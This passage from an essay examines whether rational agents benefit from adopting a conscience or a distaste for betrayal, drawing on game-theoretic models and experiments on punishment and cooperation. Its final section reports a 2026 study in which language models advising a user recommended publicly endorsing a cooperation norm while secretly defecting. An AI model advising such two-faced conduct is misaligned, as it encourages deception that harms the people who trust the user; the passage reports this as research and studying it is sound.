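Rose therefore only has to detect one pretender in five, because Bill gains little by defecting alone compared with what he loses if she refuses to cooperate. If defecting alone were worth 10 instead of 6, pretending would be worth 10 − 9*p*, and she would have to detect at least five in nine.

The calculation assumes that Rose has changed her utilities and that she correctly identifies others who have. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier gave a more general condition for people he called translucent, whose dispositions others can read better than chance but not perfectly. He was comparing constrained and straightforward maximizers, but the arithmetic is the same for people who have and haven't changed their utilities. Let *m* be the share of people who have changed. Let *g* be the probability that two of them recognize each other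 and cooperate, and *h* the probability that someone who hasn't changed exploits someone who has. In all other meetings, both defect and get 1.

Someone who has changed gains 4 over mutual defection by cooperating with another changed person, and loses 1 when an unchanged person exploits him. His average is 1 + 4*mg* − (1 − *m*)*h*. Someone who hasn't changed gains 5 when the exploitation succeeds, so his average is 1 + 5*mh*. Changing is better when

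*g*/*h* > 1 + 1/(4*m*).

So what matters is how much more often changed people succeed in cooperating than in being exploited by the rest, and how many of them there are:

| Share of people who have changed | *g* must be more than this many times *h* |
|---|---|
| All | 1.25 |
| Half | 1.5 |
| One quarter | 2 |
| One tenth | 3.5 |
| One hundredth | 26 |

The first row repeats the earlier result. If *g* is 1 and *h* is 0.8, so that people detect one pretender in five, the ratio is exactly 1.25. When only half have changed, people have to detect more than one pretender in three. The last row shows a serious problem for the first people to change. They meet almost nobody who would cooperate with them, so even a few mistakes cancel out the benefit.

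The economist Robert Frank thought that emotions could provide the necessary evidence. In a 1987 article on whether *Homo economicus* would choose a utility function with a conscience, he treated guilt as a kind of commitment. Somebody who would feel too guilty to cheat is a more attractive partner if others can tell, and signs such as blushing are hard to fake. But the signs are imperfect and checking for them takes effort, so Frank expected honest and dishonest people to coexist. If almost everyone were honest, people would stop checking and cheats would do well, but as cheats became common, people would check more carefully and honest people would do better.

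Wolpert and colleagues also think that moods and emotions often serve as personas. The human face has unusually many muscles, many of which seem to serve to show emotion, and the visible whites of the eyes reveal where a person is looking. Actors may need years to learn to imitate a feeling convincingly. Some use method acting instead, acquiring the character's feelings so that what they show is in a sense honest.

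This evidence helps Frank more than it helps someone who hopes to reason his way to a new preference. Wolpert and colleagues say that people deliberately adopt personas with small children, such as by acting less clever than they are. They think this seldom works with adults, who notice that the persona is contrived. Adults usually acquire convincing personas through habit and experience, without fully intending to. If Bill changes his preferences because he has calculated that it will benefit him, the change may be real, but Rose has more reason than usual to doubt it.

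A visible emotion may also fade too soon. Wolpert and colleagues cite a study by Grimm and Mengel of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. People who had to answer quickly rejected low offers far more often than people who had more time. A readiness to punish unfairness may thus bind a person for a few minutes but not overnight. If Bill's sympathy for Rose lasts only as long as their conversation, she should ask for the cap before he leaves.

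### How strong an aversion to have

So far Bill has lowered his 6 to a 4, but he could choose another number. If *t* is the new utility of lone defection, his distaste is worth 6 − *t*. By the earlier rule for a distaste of any size, he cooperates when *q*, the probability that Rose cooperates, is high enough:

*q* > 1/(6 − *t*).

A strong aversion, which means a low *t*, is useful when people detect pretenders only some of the time. Suppose that one person in four has changed and that people detect six pretenders in ten. Gauthier's condition holds, because *g* is 1, *h* is 0.4 and their ratio is 2.5. But among those who pass inspection, only 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4), or about 45 per cent, have really changed. Somebody whose *t* is 4 would cooperate only if that share were above 50 per cent, and so would refuse everyone who passes. People would cooperate only if they lowered *t* below 3.8.

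The drawback is that a stronger aversion is easier to exploit. If Rose has become completely indifferent to how the exchange turns out, and Bill can see it, anything she does is rational by her new utilities, so she can give away her cap with any probability. If she gives it 51 per cent of the time and *t* is 4, cooperating is worth 2.55 to Bill and defecting 2.53, so he cooperates. By her original utilities, Rose then gets 5 when she gives and 6 when she keeps, an average of 5.49. Lowering the probability towards one half would get her almost 5.5.

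She would do better this way than by having a conscience like his. For any *t*, she only has to stay just above the probability at which Bill stops cooperating:

| Bill's value for lone defection (*t*) | How likely Rose's cooperation must be | What Bill gets, by original utilities | What Rose gets, by original utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | just over 91% | about 4.5 | about 5.1 |
| 4 | just over 50% | about 2.5 | about 5.5 |
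| 1 | just over 20% | about 1 | about 5.8 |
| 0 | just over 17% | about 0.8 | about 5.8 |

As long as *t* is at least 1, Bill gets at least what he would have had from mutual defection. If *t* is below 1, Rose can make him worse off than if he had never changed. So if Bill knows how likely Rose is to cooperate, the strongest aversion he can safely have lowers the 6 to a 1. Gauthier's constrained maximizer behaves as if he had exactly that aversion.

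One can reasonably doubt that an indifferent Rose would choose 51 per cent. She could, but she would have no reason to prefer it to any other figure. Bill could also protect himself by caring, as MacIntosh recommends, about what kind of person he cooperates with and not only about how likely she is to cooperate.

The possibility of exploitation bears on a question that *Solving the Prisoners’ Dilemma* leaves open, whether anyone can change his values in a way that helps him by hurting someone else. The essay suspects not, since the other player can always keep his original values. For the exchange of caps this seems right: a Rose with her original utilities always keeps her cap, so nothing Bill does to his own can get more than 1 out of her, or push her below 1. It isn't true of games in general, as an example from Wolpert and colleagues shows. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left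 or Right, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Up** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Row chooses Down** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |

Right is always better for Column by 1. Row knows this and chooses Up, so Row gets 6 and Column gets 1. If Column visibly becomes someone who picks at random, Row expects 3 from Up and 4.5 from Down, so Row chooses Down. Column then averages 5.5, while Row's average payoff falls from 6 to 4.5, although Row kept its original values and did nothing wrong.

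Indifference also causes a problem for the theory. Wolpert and colleagues prove that if all players can become indifferent, almost any outcome can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what he could secure if the others did their worst. In the exchange of caps, each can secure 1, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection qualify. Two indifferent people are willing to cooperate with each other and to defect against anyone who turns out not to be indifferent. Wolpert and colleagues reply that people can't choose from unlimited personas, because calculating the effects of so many would take too long, and tone of voice and body language can't convey fine distinctions. The theory therefore depends on which few personas people have available, but it doesn't explain where those come from.

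### Preferences that people choose

*A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (Raub, 1990) extends the idea of choosing one's preferences to any number of people. Problematic situations, which include social dilemmas, are those in which individually rational behavior leaves everyone with a worse result than they could have had. Raub shows that people who intentionally modify the preferences they will act on can arrive at a general form of Sen's assurance preferences, which put mutual cooperation first. Lowering the 6 to a 4 is the same kind of change. The new preferences follow from the incentives people start with, which is important because simply assuming that people had become more considerate would assume the solution.

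Wolpert and colleagues ask what would happen if the available change were plain altruism instead. A charitable player gives weight *s* to his own payoff and 1 − *s* to the other player's. He must want to cooperate with a cooperator, or his charity achieves nothing. He must also want to defect against a selfish player, or selfish players will exploit him and nobody will have a reason to become charitable.

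In the exchange of caps, mutual cooperation is worth 5 to a charitable Bill, and keeping both caps is worth 6*s*, so he cooperates with a cooperator only if *s* is below 5/6. If Rose defects, giving her his cap is worth 6(1 − *s*) to him, because she gets 6, and mutual defection is worth 1. He therefore protects himself by defecting only if *s* is above 5/6. No value of *s* meets both conditions, so if Bill cares enough about Rose not to cheat her, he also cares enough to let her cheat him.

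Altruism could work if mutual defection were worth 2 each instead of 1. The second requirement would become 2 > 6(1 − *s*), so any *s* between 2/3 and 5/6 would do. With lone defection at 6 and lone cooperation at 0, such preferences are possible only if each player's payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to more than 6.

Wolpert and colleagues measure how robust this kind of cooperation is using the two margins by which a charitable player meets the requirements. They prove that these margins unavoidably trade off against what people gain by cooperating, so cooperation is most fragile where people gain most from it. With payoffs of 6 for lone defection and 5 for mutual cooperation, the two margins and the gain always add up to 4. If mutual defection is worth 2, cooperation brings each player 3 more, and the margins add up to 1. In the working matrix, cooperation brings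 each player 4 more, and the margins add up to 0.

Altruism has that defect, but a distaste for betrayal doesn't. With a *t* of 4, Bill prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector, each by 1, even though cooperation gains him 4. The distaste applies only when he betrays someone, whereas altruism also makes him value Rose's success when she betrays him. Anyone choosing preferences for a dilemma should want them to be that selective.

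Wolpert and colleagues also show that a small fine can destroy cooperation between charitable people. Keep mutual defection at 2, and let each player be able to choose between his original utilities and an *s* of 0.7:

- Without a fine, a charitable Bill gets 1.8 by his adopted utilities if he lets a selfish Rose exploit him, and 2 if he also defects. He defects, so she gets only 2. She could get 5 by becoming charitable too.
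- With a fine of 0.5 for every defection, mutual defection falls to 1.5. If Bill lets Rose exploit him, she gets 5.5, which is worth 1.65 to him. He now prefers to be exploited.
- Rose can therefore get 5.5 by staying selfish, which is better than the 5 she would get by becoming charitable. Bill can reason in the same way. They both stay selfish and end up with 1.5.

The fine is too small to deter a selfish person, since it would have to exceed the 1 gained by defecting. But it makes mutual defection bad enough that a kind person would rather give in. Economists call it crowding out when an incentive to cooperate weakens the motives people already had. The usual explanation is that the incentive changes how people feel about cooperating. In this example their feelings work as before, but the fine makes having them unprofitable.

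Eyal Winter and colleagues developed a related theory in a 2009 preprint. In what they call a mental equilibrium, the players act rationally given the preferences they have adopted, and no player could improve his original payoff by being the only one to adopt different preferences. Wolpert and colleagues criticize the theory for letting people adopt any preferences, which makes the results trivial for more than three players. The theory also assumes that players can see one another's preferences perfectly.

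People may not need visible signals if they meet more than once. Wolpert and colleagues study games in which a player can't change his persona between rounds. Others can't see the persona directly, but they can infer it from his play in the first round. In the exchange of caps, suppose Bill and Rose will meet twice, and she cooperates the second time only if he cooperated the first. If he has acquired a distaste for betrayal, he cooperates twice and gets 10. If he hasn't, he takes both caps the first time and gets 6, then gets 1 the second time, for a total of 7.

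A cunning Bill could do better than either by keeping his original utilities, giving up his cap the first time to look trustworthy, and then keeping both, for a total of 5 + 6 = 11. Wolpert and colleagues rule this out by assuming that once a player has a persona, he considers only the round he is in. Without that assumption, good behavior in the first round is weak evidence of a changed character, because a patient cheat would behave the same way.

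### Preferences that evolution selects

Much of the research on visible preferences takes what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people are born with their preferences or acquire them from others rather than choosing them. They act rationally on those preferences, but their success depends on the original payoffs, such as food or money. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. A conscience may therefore spread even if everyone who has one acts against his own material interest.

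Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analyzed this process in 2007 for people who meet at random. In their model, an outcome lasts only if no small group of newcomers with different preferences could do better than everybody else and spread. If everyone can observe everyone else's preferences, only efficient outcomes can last, which means mutual cooperation in the exchange of caps. If nobody can observe them, only Nash equilibria of the original game can last, which means mutual defection.

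Their more surprising result concerns preferences that people can observe only occasionally. As Pardo (2017) describes it in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, even a strict Nash equilibrium, from which any player would lose by switching alone, may stop being stable if a signal sometimes reveals the other person's preferences completely, however rarely. Suppose a few newcomers enter a population of defectors. They cooperate when each sees that the other is a newcomer, and otherwise defect. They get 5 when they recognize each other and 1 the rest of the time, while the defectors always get 1. The newcomers therefore do slightly better on average, even if they hardly ever recognize one another.

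Pardo shows that this depends on the signal of good character being completely reliable when it comes. If the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria remain stable, no matter how often people receive it. Gauthier's inequality explains the difference. When one person in a hundred is a newcomer, newcomers have to cooperate with each other more than 26 times as often as the others exploit them. A signal that never misleads is good enough even if it is rare, because the others never exploit the newcomers. With an almost uninformative signal, the two rates are nearly equal, and the newcomers die out.

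People can also evolve to be better at faking such signs. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) adds this possibility to a model in which people otherwise observe each other's preferences. As before, essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under mild further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is less than the effective cost of deception. In the exchange of caps, the gain is 1, so this cost must exceed 1, as would a fine that deters deviation. But nobody has to collect the cost of deception, because the deceiver bears it in developing and using the skill to deceive.

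Cooperative preferences can evolve even if nobody can see them, if people tend to meet others of their own kind. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed that evolution then favors a partly Kantian person, whom they call *Homo moralis*. This person gives some weight to his own payoff and some to the payoff he would get if everybody acted as he does. Let *k* be the second weight. In the exchange of caps, considering only his own payoff speaks for defecting by 1. Considering what would happen if everyone did the same speaks for cooperating by 4, since 5 is better than 1. Bill therefore cooperates when 4*k* > 1 − *k*, or

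*k* > 1/5.

What he expects of Rose makes no difference. Alger and Weibull found that evolution favors a weight equal to the degree of assortment, which is how much more likely people are to meet their own kind than by chance. Cooperation can therefore evolve if the degree of assortment is above 1/5. The detection threshold was also 1/5, because there too a cooperator's partners had to be at least 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate than a defector's.

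Mintz and Fu (2024), in *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*, compare four moral concerns by simulating a population in which people with higher payoffs have more successors. Anyone can meet anyone, and nobody can see how much another person cares about a norm, although people's past behavior reveals their strategies. Compassion, which gives weight to the other's payoff, led to cooperation in a wide range of games. So did universalizability, which is like Alger and Weibull's Kantian concern. A wish to act as the other person acts did not lead to cooperation by itself, nor did a wish for equal payoffs.

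Compassion works in this model because moderately compassionate people cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They protect unconditional cooperators by rewarding them and denying defectors a profit. Such people exist only in some dilemmas. If mutual defection is worth 2 and the other payoffs are as in the working matrix, anyone who gives the other person between 1/6 and 1/3 of the total weight behaves this way. In the working matrix, both limits are 1/6, so nobody falls between them, which is the same gap that the altruistic personas couldn't fill.

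These models explain how a population might come to have a conscience, but they don't show that Bill has a reason to acquire one. Suppose that *Homo moralis* has evolved in his village because families live close together and children take after their parents, so people with the same preferences tend to meet. Bill happens to be selfish. If he changed, he would still meet the same neighbors, with the same preferences, and by his original utilities he would lose 1 in every exchange. He would have a reason to change only if others could notice the change and then sought him out or treated him better.

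Wolpert and colleagues take a position between evolution and deliberate choice. They think a person learns over a lifetime which personas serve his real interests, much as he learns other habits. Personas are judged by his own original utilities rather than by the number of his descendants, though he may never have thought about it. This is probably closer to how people acquire a conscience than either calculation or natural selection alone.

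All these theories, whether about choice or evolution, also assume something about how people play once they have their preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* objects that indirect evolutionary models are usually artificially restricted to agents who play a Nash equilibrium given their adopted preferences. An agent could instead follow a fixed rule, such as giving a cap to anyone who follows the same rule, without changing how it values the outcomes. If Rose could see the rule as easily as a preference, it would persuade her just as well. Visibility therefore explains why Bill should become someone who will cooperate, but it doesn't settle whether he has to change his utilities, as MacIntosh thinks, or only his way of choosing, as Gauthier thinks.

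## What experiments show about inner motives and punishment

Experimenters can control what participants earn but not what they value, so a game that is a social dilemma in money may not be one in utilities. When someone cooperates, it is hard to know whether she already had a conscience, acquired one during the session, or only came to expect more cooperation from the other players. This problem matters less in experiments on punishment, which only have to show how people behave when others can fine them.

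### Covenants and swords

Hobbes thought that agreements were only words unless force backed them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by comparing talk alone, penalties alone, and a single discussion followed by penalties.

In their game, each of eight people divides tokens every round between a safe investment, which pays 5 cents a token, and a shared resource, which pays well if the group uses it lightly and badly if everyone invests heavily. Private and common gain conflict as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though the game isn't strictly one, because the best amount to invest depends on what the others invest. When participants couldn't talk or punish, groups with 10 tokens per person earned 37 per cent of the possible maximum. Groups with 25 tokens per person, who could overuse the resource much more, ended slightly below zero.

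Standard game theory predicts that neither remedy will help, because nobody has to keep a promise and nobody gains by paying to fine someone else. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* gives these average earnings for the 25-token game, before subtracting what people spent on fining and lost in fines:

| What participants could do | Share of the maximum they earned |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | −3% |
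| Punish | 39% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% |
| Agree on their own fines (the four groups that did) | 93% |
| Agree on their own fines (the two groups that declined) | 56% |

Talk worked even better in the 10-token game, where groups came close to the maximum and people broke their agreements only about 5 per cent of the time (19 of 368 opportunities), compared with 13 per cent in the 25-token game. Participants saw only the group's total, so they never learned who had cheated. But they still scolded the culprit, with remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and this was often enough to curb the cheating.

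Ostrom's explanation is that the participants already had a norm of keeping promises. If so, talking left their utilities unchanged but changed the outcome of cheating from "more money" to "more money and a broken promise", which they had always ranked lower. Talking also let them work out the best joint plan and gave them some reason to expect restraint from one another. The experiment can't separate these effects.

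Penalties alone did much less. Participants paid 5 to 20 cents to impose fines of 10 to 80 cents, mostly on the heaviest users, but some people who were fined retaliated against light users they suspected of fining them. The fees and fines used up the whole gain, whereas groups that also had one discussion kept 69 per cent of the maximum after paying for punishment.

The groups that set their own fines are the most relevant to the dispute about reflection. Experienced participants met to decide whether they wanted penalties. Four of the six groups did, and their members then broke the agreement only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the other two. Thinking about the dilemma together led these four groups to set up a small Hobbesian system, which they ran themselves. But six groups is a very small sample, and those that agreed on fines may have been more cooperative to begin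 with.

Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that researchers have replicated the effects of talk and of costly sanctions in various social dilemmas. In a later experiment that Ostrom helped run, participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, and talk again had a greater effect than fines, according to the press release *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

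### Punishing with nothing to gain

Ostrom and her colleagues kept the same people together for an unknown number of rounds, so a player who fined someone for overuse might profit later from that person's restraint. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tried to remove this incentive to see whether people would still punish.

Four people each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 to every member, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each person earns 32 if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If only one person free-rides, that person earns 44 and the other three earn 24 each.

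In half of the rounds, players then see the individual contributions and can assign punishment points to one another. Each point reduces the target's earnings from that round by a tenth. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, and later points cost more, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total. If each of the other three players spends one token to punish a lone free-rider, his earnings drop from 44 to 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing.

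The 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, and in an additional test nobody met the same person twice. In other sessions the groups stayed together, but the screen listed the others' contributions in a random order so nobody could build a reputation.

Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of the participants contributed nothing in the last round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the endowment. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of the participants contributed all 20 tokens in the last round, although there was no later round in which a punisher could benefit.

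In a second study, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, players again never met twice. More than four in five of the 240 students punished somebody at least once. The evidence suggested that anger at free-riders was the immediate cause. People thus often have the motive that models of enforcement by private citizens have to assume. Angry neighbours can do some of the work of a Hobbesian official, but their anger is itself an inner motive.

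The experiment is less informative about whether fear of punishment becomes a conscience. Of the 112 participants, 64 played ten rounds with punishment and then ten without. If the fines had given them a lasting and unconditional taste for contributing, they should have kept contributing after the fines stopped. Yet by the last round without punishment, most of the 112 participants were contributing nothing.

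### Punishing the wrong people

Some people punish contributors as well as free-riders. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. A punisher could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, participants punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had almost as heavily as they punished free-riders. Participants in other cities, such as Boston, rarely punished such people. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston.

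Low contributions in places like Athens are unsurprising, since fines deter free riding less when they also fall on cooperators. Some of the punishment of cooperators was probably revenge, as in Ostrom's experiments. Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished cooperators more where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. The correlation comes from a small number of places, but it suggests that private punishment works best among people who already agree on what deserves punishment.

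Revenge can also deter people from punishing. The economist Nikiforakis repeated Fehr and Gächter's experiment but let people who had been punished hit back. Contributions then fell at about the same rate as when nobody could punish, both in stable groups and among strangers. An official with a monopoly on force avoids this problem, so the result supports Hobbes's argument for such an authority.

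On average, though, penalties raise cooperation. In 2011, Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined 187 experimental results on incentives. Punishment raised cooperation by about 0.7 of a standard deviation and rewards by about 0.5, but they did not consider the difference reliable. Two years later, Balliet and Van Lange combined studies from 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies where people trusted one another more. These averages mostly measure cooperation, and a group can cooperate more without becoming richer, as the fees in Ostrom's game showed.

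### A fine that replaces a duty

Punishment can also weaken motives that people already have. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay behind with the children. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four made no change. At the centres with a fine, the number of late parents rose to roughly double, and it stayed at that level after the fine was dropped twelve weeks later.

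The working matrix shows how a fine could have this effect. Suppose Bill's distaste for betrayal has already lowered the utility of lone defection to 4. If a fine of 0.5 added to the distaste, he would have even less reason to defect. But if paying the fine makes him feel that he has settled his debt, the distaste disappears and lone defection is worth 5.5, so he now prefers it to mutual cooperation. The fine would then have to exceed 1 to deter him, the same as for someone who had never felt the distaste.

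This is crowding out of the usual kind, since the fine changes how Bill feels.

Parents may have come to value punctuality less, which would be a change of utilities, or they may have learned something about the centre. Before the fine, they couldn't be sure how seriously the centre took lateness, or what it might do to someone who was late too often. A fine of three dollars suggested that it didn't take lateness very seriously. Gneezy and Rustichini consider explanations of both kinds. Such a belief would also explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, since they could hardly unlearn it. Larger fines might well have reduced lateness, so the result is a warning about small penalties and not a general argument against enforcement.

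### Telling a new want from a new belief

The same uncertainty affects almost every claim that an experiment changed what people value. Darcet and Sornette, in *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*, quote an economist's remark that altruists behave like egoists who have learned to cooperate for fear of punishment or to fit in. This is true if experimenters only watch them cooperate, but experimenters can learn more by varying what they know and who is watching.

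Suppose Bill reads an argument against betrayal, and afterwards he gives his cap to a stranger when previously he would have kept it. The table shows which of his choices the argument should have changed, depending on how it worked:

| What the argument changed | When he doesn't know what Rose will do | When he knows she has given her cap | When he knows this and his choice is secret | The same, a month later |
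|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only his belief about Rose | Yes | No | No | No |
| Only his wish to look good | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Only what he was attending to | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How much he values the outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row describes a Bill who already disliked betrayal but didn't trust Rose. Even without the argument, he would have given her his cap once he had hers, so the argument doesn't change that choice. The last column is the least reliable, because a real change in values might fade in a month, or a reminder might bring the argument back to mind. The table can't distinguish a change of utilities from a switch to Gauthier's constrained maximization, because both would lead to the same choices.

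*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used part of this method to explain why contributions to public goods decline. Participants first stated how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give, knowing that these answers could determine their earnings. They then played a series of ordinary rounds and estimated in each round what the others would contribute. The first task measures what people want to do given the others' behaviour, and the estimates measure their beliefs.

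Many participants were willing to contribute more if others did, but wanted to give somewhat less than the others. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that this preference drives the decline. For example, if everyone wants to give 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, and they start at 10 tokens, they will give 8 in the second round and about 1.3 in the tenth, even though their preferences stay the same.

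A fall in contributions is therefore poor evidence that a conscience has weakened or was never there. This also limits what we can infer from Fehr and Gächter's unpunished rounds. Punishment may have left some participants with a taste for contributing when others do, and they would then have given less and less as others cut their contributions.

Other experiments show that behaviour can depend heavily on wording and on the wish to look good. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews many of them. Participants in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated at different rates depending on whether experimenters called it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". They also behaved differently when the options were called "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B. The money was the same each time, and a label is unlikely to have changed anyone's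 basic wants in a few minutes. It may have drawn their attention to a moral reason they already accepted, or changed what they expected the other person to do.

Even giving money to a stranger does not necessarily show concern for the stranger. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In a version by the economist John List, the dictator had $10 and the other person had $5. About 70 per cent of dictators gave something, most often $2.50. When List also let them take a dollar from the other person, the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20 per cent took the dollar. In another experiment, some dictators gave up a dollar to avoid playing.

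Someone who simply wanted the other person to have $2.50 more wouldn't change his mind because taking had become possible. Capraro and colleagues conclude that people care about doing what they see as right, and that this can't be expressed as a preference about money alone. A critic might say that some of them care more about not seeming mean. Either way, a utility function for real people has to describe outcomes in more detail than payoff tables usually do. A change in wording can then change the outcome a person thinks she is choosing without changing her utilities.

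### Recognizing a cooperator

Rose can reward a better character only if she notices it. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people notice in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour and could promise to cooperate. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma in private with each of the other two, and predicted what those two would do.

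About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. Of the people others expected to cooperate, 81 per cent did. Of those others expected to defect, 57 per cent defected, although only 26 per cent of all choices were defections. The predictions were therefore much better than chance but not very reliable.

These figures imply that participants spotted about four in ten defectors, twice the one in five that the working matrix requires if nobody mistakes a cooperator for a defector. But they also misjudged about one in nine cooperators. If two players make such mistakes independently, they are almost exactly at the threshold of Gauthier's condition for translucent people. Half an hour of conversation may therefore be just about enough to make a cooperative character worth having, at least where most people already have one.

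The experiment supports Frank's idea that people can partly read one another, but it doesn't show what they detected. A participant who expected the others to cooperate may have sounded friendlier, so her partners may have detected that belief rather than a motive. Also, no participant had just changed character to win a stranger's trust, and such a change would probably be harder to detect.

### Arguments, training and time to think

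If reasoning can change what people want, moral argument should sometimes change what they do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested an ordinary university ethics lesson. They assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes.

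Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that it was unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29 per cent of the second. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among those who had studied meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

The change was small, but these were real purchases, and the students had little reason to think that a philosopher would read their receipts, so a wish to look good to the teacher is an unlikely explanation. New information is a likelier one, because a student who had always disliked cruelty might have learned how farms treat animals. In a follow-up study, the same researchers showed some students a film with footage from factory farms, and it made no detectable difference beyond the reading and discussion. This gives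 some support to the idea that argument mattered, but it doesn't show that a basic want changed, since people can also learn from an argument what follows from wants they already have. The students also had no dilemma to escape. The lesson gave them moral reasons to care about animals, whereas MacIntosh's Bill needs to acquire a concern because having it will benefit him.

Practice may change motives more directly. In the ReSource project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, around 300 adults did nine months of mental training in three-month modules. One module trained attention, another trained compassion and the handling of difficult emotions, and the third trained people to take other perspectives on themselves and others. Anne Böckler and colleagues reported in 2018 that altruistic behaviour, such as donating money, rose after the compassion module, but they did not find this effect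 for the other two.

This result fits MacIntosh's second account, in which preferences change through training, better than his first, in which seeing the advantage of a preference is enough to adopt it. The module closest to reasoning about other people's minds didn't make participants more generous. But people who sign up for months of mental training may already want to become kinder, and they know what a compassion course is meant to do.

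David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012) that thinking makes people less cooperative. In one of their experiments, groups of four played a public goods game online. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Those who decided quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more. Rand and colleagues suggested that cooperation becomes an intuitive habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, but that on reflection, people realize they could earn more in this game by keeping the money.

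That result would count against reasoning as a route to cooperation, but the comparison left out participants who missed their time limits. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. Among people who obeyed the limits, those who decided quickly again gave more, by about 10 points. But almost two-thirds of the people under time pressure had been too slow. Slow deciders may differ from fast ones in other ways, such as finding the game confusing, so leaving them out can make the groups unequal. When the replication included everyone, the difference was −0.4 points, or practically nothing.

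The full comparison is the better test because only it preserves the random assignment. It suggests that a few extra seconds do not create or destroy cooperation, though the effect of time pressure is hard to judge when so many people ignore the limit. In ten seconds, people can notice which option earns more money, but they hardly have time to ask whether they would do better with different preferences.

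### Language models that write rules or follow norms

Two experiments from 2026 raise similar questions about artificial agents. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had groups of six agents, all running on the same language model, propose rules for themselves and vote on them without debate. In 30 runs, no agent proposed that agents should pay to punish one another. But only the ten runs with a public goods game explicitly offered that option, and the paper's table records other penalties in 29 of the 30 runs, such as deductions for contributing too little. The agents wrote these rules as if some authority would apply them, but the simulation had none. A search program that optimized the rules from outside found a different set for the public goods game, which told agents to contribute everything and to spend one token on punishing anyone who hadn't. Groups with those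 rules scored higher, 0.47 against 0.38 on a scale with a practical maximum of about 0.6. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the gap to punishment. But their appendix measures conflict in this game by the tokens that agents spent on punishing, and the figure is zero in every run. The improvement must therefore have come from the instruction to contribute or from the mere threat of a fine.

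In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) varied the utilities described in a prompt that asked three language models to advise a user in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with 1,000 runs for each version. The models were also told what percentage of the user's community thought it good to cooperate. With the payoffs alone, they almost always chose defection. When the prompt added that the user cared about money, fitting in with the community and being consistent, all three began to choose cooperation once at least half of the community favoured it. But if the user also had to state a belief in public, the models recommended endorsing the norm and then defecting. In studies of people too, what someone says about a norm may reveal little about what she will do. The experimenters chose the new utility function and wrote it into the prompt as a fact about the user, and the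 models worked out what suited it, so this wasn't self-revision. Bill would be revising himself only if he chose the distaste on the basis of his own original utilities.
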